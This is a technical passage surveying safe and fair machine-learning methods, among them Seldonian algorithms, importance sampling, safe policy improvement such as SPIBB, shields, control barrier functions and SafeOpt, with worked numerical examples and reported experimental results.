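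The search is the slow part of the computation. Metevier and colleagues (2019) developed RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for one-step decisions such as approving a loan. It searches by trying solutions and comparing their scores. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that this makes RobinHood hard to apply to large data sets with many variables, and that its results can be overly conservative. A different search method can address the scaling problem. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* gives gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, as one option. It adjusts the model and a weight λ for each constraint together. This is the automatic tuning that Ramirez and colleagues recommend, with a safety test added afterward. The weights can make the search oscillate around the limit, but the toolkit's developers found that an optimizer with momentum, which averages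 recent steps, reduced this in every problem they tried.

### From a typed expression to a bound

A miss rate is a simple average, so a single bound is enough. Many definitions of fairness combine several averages. The 80% rule, for example, requires one group's approval rate to be at least 0.8 times the other's. The bounds above need unbiased estimates, which are right on average. Each approval rate has an unbiased estimate, but the ratio of two such estimates is generally biased. Thomas and colleagues therefore compute an interval for each rate and then combine the intervals.

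The Seldonian Toolkit does this for any expression the user types. For the 15-point limit on the gap between men's and women's loan approval rates, the user writes

abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15

where PR is the positive rate, here the share of applicants whom the model approves. The software moves everything to one side to get g and breaks the expression into a tree. The two approval rates are at the ends of the branches, and the subtraction and the absolute value are further up. It then divides δ among the rates, computes an interval for each, and works its way up the tree until it has an upper bound on g.

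Suppose δ = 0.05 and the held-out data contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The candidate approves 50% of the men and 44% of the women. By default each rate gets half of δ, or 0.025. Because of the absolute value, the software needs both a lower and an upper bound on each rate, and Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.BaseNode* describes separate shares of δ for the two. If they are equal, each bound gets 0.0125, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

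men: 45.3% to 54.7%
women: 39.3% to 48.7%

The largest difference these intervals allow is 54.7 − 39.3, or about 15.4 points. This is just over the limit, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found even though the observed gap is only 6 points. With t-test bounds the largest difference would be 13.1 points and the candidate would pass.

The intervals work because all four bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − 4 × 0.0125 = 95%, and when they do, the true gap lies within the range they allow. The resulting bound is loose, however, because the calculation assumes the rate for men is at the top of its interval while the rate for women is at the bottom. For a plain difference, Thomas and colleagues use a better method in their regression algorithm. They pair each person in one group with a person in the other, take the difference within each pair, and bound the average difference directly.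 In the loan example, this method with Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 14.6 points, so the candidate passes.

Wide confidence intervals are a bigger problem for constraints written as ratios. The same candidate approves women at 0.88 times the rate of men, but with the Hoeffding intervals the ratio could be as low as 39.3/54.7, or 0.72, so the candidate fails the 80% rule. If the interval for a denominator includes zero, the ratio has no finite bound and the candidate cannot pass. The way a user writes a constraint can therefore affect how much data the algorithm needs, even when two versions express much the same concern.

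The software divides δ into fewer shares where it can. A rate that appears several times in an expression gets only one share, and the software computes only the bounds that affect the final result. A user can also divide δ unequally, for instance by giving a larger share to a small group whose rate is harder to estimate.

### What the toolkit offers

Besides approval rates, an expression can contain error rates, average squared error, constants, basic arithmetic and functions such as min and max. A condition can combine attributes, as in a limit on the false-positive rate for women of one race. Developers can add their own measures, including ones that are not averages, if they also supply a way to bound them.

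Seldonian Toolkit's tutorial shows a complete run in which the average squared error of a regression line must be at most 2.0 and at least 1.25, with δ = 0.1 for each constraint. The lower limit is artificial. It was added to make the constraints conflict with the objective, since the best line for the simulated data has an error of 1. The software returned a line with a slope of about 0.17 (the best slope is 1) and an error of 1.61 on the held-out data. The two safety tests put the error on future data above about 1.49 and below about 1.73, so the line passed both.

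Hoag and colleagues designed the toolkit to work with models that developers already have, including neural networks built in the widely used PyTorch library. It supports only models with a fixed set of adjustable parameters, which excludes random forests, for example. A companion library runs a Seldonian algorithm many times on data sets of different sizes and plots accuracy, how often the algorithm returns a solution, and how often the returned solutions break the constraint. Seldonian ML also lists research in which a computer checked the proofs behind the guarantees. Such a check can rule out mathematical mistakes, but the user can still write the wrong constraint.

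### Testing a policy on another policy's data

The fracture model can be tested on old X-rays because its predictions do not change what is in them. A policy, however, affects what happens next, so hospital records collected under one dosing policy do not show what would have happened to the same patients under another.

In the reinforcement learning algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, the user's measure of harm applies to a history, the record of one episode such as a day of treatment. The algorithm's g is the average harm under the new policy minus the average under the baseline policy, so it needs an estimate of both averages.

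The baseline policy produced the data, so its average harm is easy to estimate. For the new policy, the algorithm uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to the recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often. The weight of a decision is

probability of the action under the new policy / probability of the action under the baseline policy

Suppose the baseline policy gives a high dose with probability 0.2 and a low dose with probability 0.8, and the new policy would use 0.6 and 0.4. A high dose gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a low dose gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. In 100 records, 20 patients received the high dose and 5 of them were harmed, while 80 received the low dose and 4 were harmed. The harm rate under the baseline policy was 9%. The estimate for the new policy is

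(5 × 3 + 4 × 0.5) / 100 = 17%

A direct calculation gives the same result. High doses caused harm 25% of the time and low doses 5% of the time, and 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%. The weighted measurements can go into the same bounds as before.

The estimate is unbiased only if the baseline policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. If no patient ever received a particular dose, the algorithm cannot estimate that dose's effect by reweighting the data. The algorithm also needs the probability that the baseline policy gave each action, so the toolkit's format for this kind of data has a column for it.

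Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, used importance sampling to constrain the long-term effects of a classifier's decisions on people. In their example, a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan without reducing the savings of a disadvantaged group two years later. The bank has data on savings only under its old classifier, so the algorithm treats each prediction as an action and weights the recorded savings to estimate the effect of a new classifier. They tested the algorithm on records of young people leaving foster care, with simulated long-term effects. With 4,096 records, it returned a model in 91% of trials, and none of those models broke the limits. They set the threshold at the average outcome observed under the old classifier and treated that average as a fixed number. Thomas and colleagues are more cautious in their insulin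 algorithm, where the test also allows for error in the estimate of the baseline policy's harm.

### Why long sequences are hard

A loan decision needs one weight, but a history with several decisions needs the product of all their weights. If a patient receives ten high doses in a row, each with a weight of 3, the weight of the history is

3¹⁰ = 59,049

About one history in 165 would consist of ten high doses under the new policy, compared with about one in 10 million under the baseline policy. A data set of 10,000 histories collected under the baseline policy will almost certainly contain no such case, so the estimate will leave out any harm that such histories would cause. If one does appear and the patient was harmed, it alone adds 5.9 to the estimated average harm, although the true average cannot be more than 1.

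The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare huge values make up for the many that are too low, but it varies too much to be useful. If the probabilities are the same at every step, the weight of a ten-step history has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 32. Hoeffding's inequality is affected even more, because the range b grows from 1 to 59,049. A margin of three percentage points, which required 1,665 cases for the fracture model, would require about 5.8 trillion histories. The t-test gives smaller margins, but it underestimates the spread when the data contain none of the rare histories with large weights, just as it did for rare tumors.

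The insulin algorithm makes only one random choice per day, which avoids the product of weights. Its policies are settings of the bolus calculator, and a solution is a probability distribution over those settings. The algorithm draws one setting at the start of each day and uses it for every meal, so each day has one weight, however many meals the patient eats. The new distribution can include only settings that the original one could have produced, so the algorithm can refine a physician's proposed range but not go beyond it.

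This algorithm also does not split the data. It takes a short list of candidate distributions supplied in advance, rather than searching for one, and tests each on the full data set. To allow for the repeated tests, it divides δ by the number of candidates plus one, with the extra share going to the baseline policy. With four candidates and δ = 5%, each bound may fail with probability at most 1%, so the probability that any of the five fails is at most 5%. The algorithm returns the passing candidate with the highest estimated return. The bounds become looser as the list grows, so the method suits a user with only a few ideas for improving a treatment.

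Later reinforcement learning algorithms keep the candidate search and the safety test but estimate harm differently. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) cites one by Chandak and colleagues (2020) that uses both steps in environments that change over time. Seldonian ML lists another that replaces importance sampling with a learned model of the environment. Simulating the new policy in such a model avoids multiplying importance weights, but errors in the model become errors in the estimate of g.

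## Fixing safety as doing no worse than the current policy

Safe policy improvement takes the job of defining harm away from the user. The designer decides in advance that a policy is unsafe if its expected return is lower than the baseline policy's, and builds an algorithm that satisfies

Pr(ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ is a policy's expected return, π is the policy that the algorithm outputs, and π_b is the baseline policy. The slack ζ is how much expected return π may lose relative to π_b and still count as safe. In Seldonian terms, g is always ρ(π_b) − ζ − ρ(π).

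A hospital or company that already measures return can use such an algorithm without specifying any harms. It does not have to choose a threshold either, because the baseline supplies one, and people have already lived with the baseline's results. The protection is most valuable where a bad policy would stay in use for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives as examples crop management and clinical tests, where results can take years to appear, and software on many separate devices that nobody can patch quickly.

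The fixed definition also helps the designer. An algorithm that only has to compare a new policy with the baseline can keep the baseline in some situations and change it in others. It can also ignore any uncertainty that affects both policies equally.

### Testing the new policy as a whole

The earliest of the three main methods, high-confidence policy improvement, uses neither of these advantages. It runs the usual candidate search on a fifth of the recorded episodes and the safety test on the rest. The candidate passes if a lower bound on its return, computed by importance sampling, reaches the user's minimum. In their 2015 experiments, Thomas and colleagues set that minimum to an estimate of the baseline's return, so the guarantee did not cover errors in the estimate.

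With few episodes, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the training data and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the new policy with the baseline:

probability of an action = α × new policy + (1 − α) × baseline

With α = 0.5, an action that the baseline chooses 40% of the time can end up with any probability from 20% to 70%. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly training on one part of the training data and checking the result on another.

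In the mountain car test problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With a bound that is valid for any distribution, the algorithm improved the policy after 900 episodes, and mixing reduced this to 400. With a bootstrap bound, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data 2,000 times, the algorithm improved the policy after as few as 50 episodes when it ran repeatedly as data accumulated. Bootstrap bounds can be wrong more often than the permitted rate δ, set here to 5%, but in mountain car the algorithm wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time with every type of bound. It made no such errors in a small grid problem or in an advertising problem based on real data.

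Running the algorithm repeatedly also produced better policies from the same number of episodes. A single run on 200 episodes with the t-test or the bootstrap gave an average return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeated runs gave between 0.7 and 0.86. Each accepted policy collects the next batch of data, so later batches contain more of the behavior that a good policy needs.

On long histories, importance sampling usually gives an average that is too low, because the largest weights are so rare. This is less dangerous for returns than for harm, because underestimating a return leads the algorithm to reject a good policy, while underestimating harm can lead it to accept a bad one. In a simulation with similarly skewed data, the bound that is valid for any distribution was never wrong in 100,000 trials. If a harm has a known maximum, a designer can get the same protection by computing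 a lower bound on how much harm the policy avoids.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a whole policy. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) object that this is too restrictive when the data cover some situations well and others badly. They use the data to build a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A state describes the situation, such as a patient's condition. They also compute a margin of error for each estimated probability. Many models fit within these margins, and with high probability the true environment is one of them.

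A cautious test would compare the new policy's return in its worst model with the baseline's return in its best model. Petrik and colleagues give an example where this test rejects a better policy. Both policies pass through the same uncertain state, so they share the same worst and best models. In the worst model, the new policy earns −9 and the baseline −10. In the best model, the new policy earns 11 and the baseline 10. The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it earns 1 more than the baseline in both models.

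Their method evaluates both policies in the same model ξ and looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain:

choose π to maximize the minimum, over all compatible ξ, of ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ)

The baseline has a gain of 0 over itself in every model, so the best policy's guaranteed gain is never negative. If the true environment is among the compatible models, that policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

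The best policy may have to choose between actions at random. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first model and 0 in the second, while another gains 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing each action half the time gains 0.5 on average in both models.

Petrik and colleagues prove that this optimization problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. They propose an approximation that treats the model as exact for the actions the baseline takes, since the data usually contain many examples of those. In a test on buying and selling electricity with a battery, where the only unknown was how prices change, the approximation gave the best results in most cases. But Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline gives every action some probability, the approximation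 treats the whole model as exact and so amounts to ordinary learning with no protection.

### Keeping the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues' own method, SPIBB, replaces this difficult optimization with a simple rule about counts. The name stands for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state, and use the data to estimate a model of the environment.
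2. Estimate the value of each action, which is the return to expect after taking it once and then following the current policy.
3. In each state, keep the baseline's probability for every action with a count below a cutoff N. Give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy stops changing.

The table shows one pass through step 3 in a state with four actions and a cutoff of 50. The last column shows a looser variant, which can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it.

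| Action | Times tried | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 200 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Third | 30 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The third and fourth actions are below the cutoff, so SPIBB keeps their probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The other 0.7 goes to the second action, which has a higher estimated value than the first. This raises the policy's estimated value in this state from 1.47 to 1.67. Ordinary reinforcement learning would always choose the third action, whose estimated value of 3.0 comes from only 30 tries and may be due to luck. The looser variant also moves the fourth action's 0.1 to the second, because the fourth has a lower estimated value.

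SPIBB's guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln( 2|X||A|2^|X| / δ ) ) − estimated gain

V_max is the largest possible size of a return, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The estimated gain is how much the new policy improves on the baseline's return in the estimated model. Laroche and colleagues call the bound Bayesian because they define 1 − δ as a probability over possible environments given one data set. In a Seldonian guarantee, the probability is instead over the data sets that one environment could produce.

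The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The baseline must be known and must have produced the data. The counts in the table would violate this last condition, because a baseline that chooses the third action 20% of the time would have tried it about 147 times in 733 visits, not 30.

At practical cutoffs, the bound can be too loose to rule out any possible loss. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 cells with four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With a cutoff of N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128, while the largest possible loss is 1. Lowering that term to 0.1 would require a cutoff of about 33 million tries of each action in each cell.

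SPIBB did far better in the experiments than the bound guarantees. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times and measured the average return in the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but regularly produced disastrous policies, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that even large data sets contained only one or two examples of them. With a cutoff of 20, SPIBB stayed safe by this measure, and with large data sets it came close to the best possible return. The looser variant, which has no proof, was usually both safer and better than the proven version. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe too, although the researchers ran it with δ = 0.9, which gave it the best performance.

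SPIBB's advantage depends on the quality of the baseline. On randomly generated problems with a nearly optimal baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning was also safe, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. SPIBB also requires the baseline to collect the data, but this seems to matter less in practice. SPIBB still beat its competitors when a random policy collected the data, though it was not completely safe with cutoffs of 10 or less and at most 20 episodes.

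Laroche and colleagues also trained a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. This task has too many states to count, so they replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contained. The proof does not cover this version. Ordinary learning produced a policy worse than the baseline, whereas SPIBB improved on the baseline's average return. With a cutoff of 8 or more, SPIBB also improved the worst 10% of results.

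A sharp cutoff treats an action tried 49 times very differently from one tried 50 times. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) instead gives each state a budget for changes, and moving probability between uncertain actions uses more of it. If the budget is 0.1 and the errors for two actions are 0.1 and 0.4, moving a probability p from one to the other uses 0.1p + 0.4p = 0.5p, so the algorithm can move at most 0.2. In experiments, this improved both safety and average return over SPIBB with a cutoff of 10.

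### Getting more from the same data

In Laroche and colleagues' formula, the required cutoff is roughly proportional to the number of states, because the term 2^|X| appears inside a logarithm. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives a newer bound in which the logarithm is ln(8|X|²|A|²/δ). For 1,000 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, this lowers the logarithm from about 705 to about 22. Even so, Engelen and colleagues note that researchers usually pick a cutoff by hand and then compute how much return the new policy might lose.

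Engelen and colleagues' own method saves data by using known similarities between states. On a slippery floor, for example, a robot may have the same unknown chance of slipping everywhere. If it has tried to move forward 10 times in each of 25 places, SPIBB with a cutoff of 50 would keep the baseline policy in all of them. Engelen and colleagues pool the 250 tries, which lets the algorithm change the policy in every place. They can also remove, before seeing any data, actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy whatever the unknown probabilities are. Together, these techniques reduced the data needed by several orders of magnitude in their experiments.

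To get these savings, the user has to know which probabilities are equal. Someone who understands a robot's mechanics may find that easier than defining harm, but a doctor may not.

### Harm that does not lower the return

No amount of data helps if the return leaves out or underweights the harm that people care about. Take a return for blood sugar like the one in the insulin study, where the penalty is the squared distance from 108 mg/dL, doubled for readings below it. Suppose that under the baseline a patient spends 40% of the day at 208 and the rest at 108. Under a new policy, the patient spends 10% of the day at 208, 5% at 58 and the rest at 108. The average penalties are

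baseline: 0.40 × 100² = 4,000
new policy: 0.10 × 100² + 0.05 × 2 × 50² = 1,250

The new policy has a much better return, so it is safe by the fixed definition. But the patient's blood sugar is now below 70 mg/dL for 72 minutes a day, up from none. That is 5% of the day, and the international consensus allows less than 4%. With more data, a safe policy improvement algorithm would accept the new policy with even higher confidence, whereas a Seldonian algorithm that limits low blood sugar to the baseline's level would reject it given enough data.

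The designer could penalize low readings more heavily, but the new policy would look worse only if the penalty were more than 24 times that for equally distant high readings, instead of twice. The 24 depends on how much high blood sugar the new policy removes, so it would be different for another patient. Choosing λ for a soft constraint poses the same difficulty. Thomas and colleagues objected in 2019 that this kind of fixed definition rules out problems where the undesirable behavior does not coincide with a lower return.

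### Adding the user's own measures

SPIBB's fallback on the baseline does not depend on what the return measures. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to combine SPIBB with the Seldonian approach. The user supplies several reward signals, such as one for survival and one for side effects, and a weight λ for each. The algorithm maximizes the weighted sum of the returns while ensuring, with high probability, that the new policy does about as well as the baseline on each one. A mistake in the weights can therefore make the policy less useful, but it should not make any of the listed outcomes much worse than under the baseline.

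A limit on the weighted sum alone would not give this protection, because a large gain on one measure could offset a loss on another.

In each state, the algorithm solves a small optimization problem with two kinds of limits. The first is soft SPIBB's budget for uncertain changes. The second requires that the new action probabilities be estimated to do at least as well as the baseline on every measure. An action that improves survival but causes side effects can gain probability only if changes to the other actions make up for those side effects. With a budget of ε, the loss on any measure is guaranteed to be at most εV_max / (1 − γ). The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of measures, so adding one requires hardly any more.

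Satija and colleagues first tested this on 100 random grids, where an agent had to reach a goal quickly while avoiding pits. They counted a failure whenever a policy did worse than the baseline on either measure. Maximizing the weighted sum alone failed often, regardless of the amount of data. Requiring the policy to do no worse than the baseline in the estimated model, without a budget, also failed often when data were scarce. Multi-objective SPIBB with a tuned budget kept the failure rate below the chosen limit of 10%. A version of high-confidence policy improvement that tests each measure separately also stayed below 10%, but it gained less from the same data.

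The second test used the records of 20,954 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policies chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One measure gave 100 points if a patient survived and −100 if not. The other added 10 points for every treatment that doctors had used fewer than 10 times in similar situations, so a lower score is better.

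| Weights | Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doctors (baseline) | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted sum alone | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | Multi-objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Both equal | Weighted sum alone | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Both equal | Multi-objective SPIBB | 86.8 | 2.5 |

When rare treatments had no weight, maximizing the weighted sum doubled the rare-treatment score, while multi-objective SPIBB kept it at the doctors' level. Multi-objective SPIBB still depended on the weights. With all the weight on survival, it improved the survival score by only 1.3 points, although with equal weights it found a policy that met both limits and scored over 20 points higher.

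The survival scores are estimates from old records, and some are hard to believe. Without discounting, a score of 97.7 would mean that about 99% of patients survive, compared with 82% under the doctors. Satija and colleagues warn that their results do not show that any of the policies is ready for hospital use.

The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, and in 722 of them doctors usually gave no vasopressors. A policy trained only on survival recommended vasopressors in 562 of those 722 groups, often in large doses, while multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended them in 93.

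A simpler fixed rule would be to delete rare treatments from the data before training. When Satija and colleagues deleted those used fewer than 100 times, ordinary learning produced a policy with a survival score of 11.3. Treating rarity as a separate measure, with the same definition of rare, produced a policy with a score of 86.8.

All these limits are relative to the baseline, so if the current treatment causes too much harm, the new one may cause just as much. Satija and colleagues describe an extension in which the user sets an absolute threshold and the algorithm returns No Solution Found if the data cannot support it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) makes the same criticism of SPIBB, which assumes that the baseline is safe. In its method, the user lists the unsafe states and the possible transitions between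 states. The algorithm uses the data to compute a pessimistic estimate of the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. It removes actions for which this estimate is too low before running SPIBB. In most experiments on four test problems, this prevented unsafe policies and raised both average and worst-case returns, especially when data were scarce.

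## Fixing safety as never leaving a set of safe states

In control engineering, a system is safe if it stays inside a given set of states. If a drone must fly below a ceiling of 3 meters, then a safe policy keeps it below 3 meters at every moment of every flight. As a formula, the requirement is

x_k ∈ S for every step k and every permitted starting state

where S is the safe set and x_k is the state at step k. Many engineers also want this to hold while the system is learning, when its policy is still poor.

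The case for such a strict definition is that a limit on average harm lets safe runs offset harmful ones. If the limit is an average harm of 1 per run, a machine that causes no harm in 99 runs and a harm of 100 in the next meets it exactly, but this does not protect the person harmed in the hundredth run. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object to algorithms that let episodes below a limit cancel out episodes above it, since avoiding one collision does not undo an earlier crash. If a single crash can kill someone, even a few crashes during learning are unacceptable.

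### Ruling out actions in advance

A shield blocks an action if it could make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that holds 100 liters. Each second, between 0 and 1 liter flows out, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in if the valve is open. The user requires that the tank never run dry or fill up, and that the valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learning algorithm tries to save energy within these limits.

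If the valve opens at 94 liters, 6 liters could flow in over the next three seconds while nothing flows out, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore does not let the valve open above 93 liters, although a level of 94 does not itself break a rule.

To find such limits, software treats the problem as a game in which the environment may do anything that the model allows:

1. Combine the rule and the model into a list of possible situations (602 for the tank).
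2. Remove the situations that break the rule.
3. Remove every situation from which the environment can force the system into one already removed, whatever the controller does. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining situation, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another remaining situation.

The shield can give the learning algorithm a list of allowed actions, or it can replace the algorithm's choice when that choice is unsafe. Either way, the proof does not depend on how the algorithm learns, so the policy can be a neural network. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated car that learned to drive around a block. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car learned faster than an unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after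 training, because the policy may never have learned to avoid the unsafe actions.

The model can be crude. For the tank, it needs only the highest and lowest possible flows, not their probabilities. But the guarantee no longer applies if a pipe bursts and 5 liters flow out each second. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that a model is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

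### Slowing down before the edge

Control barrier functions do a similar job for quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed. The designer writes a function h that measures the safety margin and is zero or more inside the safe set. At each step, the controller must choose an action that satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

where γ is above 0 and at most 1. Suppose h is the gap between a slow robot and a wall. If the gap is 10 m and γ = 0.2, the next gap must be at least 8 m, and the one after that at least 6.4 m. After ten steps it is still at least 1.07 m. As *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) explains, h can shrink only as fast as a geometric sequence, which never falls below zero. A smaller γ keeps the system further from the boundary, while γ = 1 would let the robot reach the wall in one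 step.

A program called a safety filter can enforce the condition by replacing each unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the robot chooses a speed every half second and its policy outputs 6 m/s, the gap would shrink from 10 m to 7 m. The filter lowers the speed to 4 m/s, which leaves a gap of 8 m.

The definition in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also requires that every state in the safe set have at least one action that satisfies the condition. For a car, the gap alone fails this requirement. At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s each second, a car needs 25 m to stop, so no action can save it when the gap is 10 m. A better h subtracts the stopping distance from the gap:

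h = gap − speed² / (2 × 8)

With a gap of 40 m at 20 m/s, the margin h is 15 m.

For more complicated machines, such a function is hard to find. Some methods check every point on a grid of states, but a grid with 100 values for each of ten quantities has 10²⁰ points. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids the grid by using a backup policy. The method starts with a small region, such as steady hovering, where a simple controller provably keeps the machine safe, and trains the backup policy to return the machine there quickly. At every step, a final layer of the main policy simulates this return and adjusts the chosen action so that a safe return stays possible. The trained backup policy needs no proof of its own, because the simulation shows where it works.

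They tested the method on a drone that had to follow a vertical loop as closely as possible without rising above 3 m, although the top of the loop was at 3.5 m. Each row of the table covers 10,000 episodes.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Penalty weight λ adjusted automatically | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
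| Earlier barrier function method | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Backup method, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Backup method, trained backup | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty nearly kept the drone within the limit, with a worst violation of only 4 mm. But it gave no guarantee, and its position error was nearly twice that of the trained backup. The backup method's safety came entirely from its final layer. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer after training, the drone broke the limit in every episode. When they trained a policy without the layer and added it afterward, every episode was safe, but the drone followed the loop 41–45% less accurately.

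The proof assumes that the designer knows exactly how the machine responds to each action. The 100% safety rates therefore confirm that the method works under this assumption, but they are weaker evidence that it would keep a real drone safe in gusty wind.

### Learning outward from a safe start

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The algorithm is designed to search for the best setting of a system without ever testing one that performs below a threshold, and it needs no model of the system. They tried it on movie recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified version to tune the controller of a real drone.

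The user supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe. From the results so far, the algorithm predicts the performance of untested settings and the uncertainty of each prediction, which is larger for settings that are less like the tested ones. In the drone experiments, it treated a setting as safe if

predicted performance − 2 × uncertainty ≥ threshold

Suppose the threshold is 2. A setting close to the tested ones has a predicted performance of 5 and an uncertainty of 1, so its lower bound (the prediction minus twice the uncertainty) is 3 and the algorithm may try it. A setting further away has the same prediction but an uncertainty of 2, so its lower bound is 1 and the algorithm may not try it yet. If testing the first setting reduces the uncertainty of the second to 1.2, the second's lower bound rises to 2.6 and the algorithm may try it too. The algorithm considers only safe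 settings that might be the best or whose tests might show that more settings are safe, and it tests the most uncertain of these.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the drone without a failure. They defined safety as adequate performance because unstable controllers usually perform badly. Like safe policy improvement, this definition does not protect against harms that leave performance high.

SafeOpt may also never find the best setting, because it cannot cross a dangerous region to reach good settings on the other side. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out this limitation and avoids it by requiring a larger set of safe settings at the start. The original algorithm also must be given a limit on how sharply performance can change from one setting to the next. Berkenkamp and colleagues removed this requirement, but their version relies on the uncertainty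 estimates being right.

An algorithm seems to need some knowledge of a safe start. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both stay within its limits from the first episode and learn to perform nearly as well as the best safe policy. Their own safe algorithm starts with a policy known to stay strictly within the limits, such as doing nothing, and mixes it with others that may perform better. If such a policy exists but is unknown, another of their algorithms can find one, with some early violations whose total stays bounded however long the algorithm runs. These limits apply in expectation over each episode, which is weaker than safety at every step. Doing nothing is also unsafe in some settings, such as for a drone in midair.

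### When the model is wrong or missing

A barrier function can tolerate a model with small errors. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that if the model's error at each step is at most e, h never falls below

−L × e / γ

where L is the most that h can change per unit of error. For the robot and the wall, L = 1. If the model can be wrong by 0.1 m per step and γ = 0.2, the robot could end up 0.5 m past the boundary, so the designer should draw the boundary 0.5 m in front of the wall. With γ = 0.05, the buffer would have to be 2 m, because small errors add up over a slower approach.

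The designer still has to know e, and wear or a new surface can increase it after deployment. Two papers estimate the error with conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction. If 95% of the errors on held-out data were below 0.1 m, for example, the margin is about 0.1 m. The resulting safety guarantees hold with some probability rather than with certainty. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) builds such a margin into the safety constraint while the system learns. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines the margins with a calculation of every state the system might reach, without assuming that the system changes smoothly.

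*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that learns its model of the system during training. Before each action, the shield predicts the states the system would pass through if it took the action and then switched to a backup controller. It surrounds each predicted state with a region that should contain the true state with very high probability. It allows the action only if all these regions are safe and the last one lies where the backup controller is known to work.

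This shield allowed some violations early in training, before its model was accurate, but at the end of training it prevented every violation in ten simulated tasks. A standard method that adjusts λ automatically was never safe in four of those tasks.

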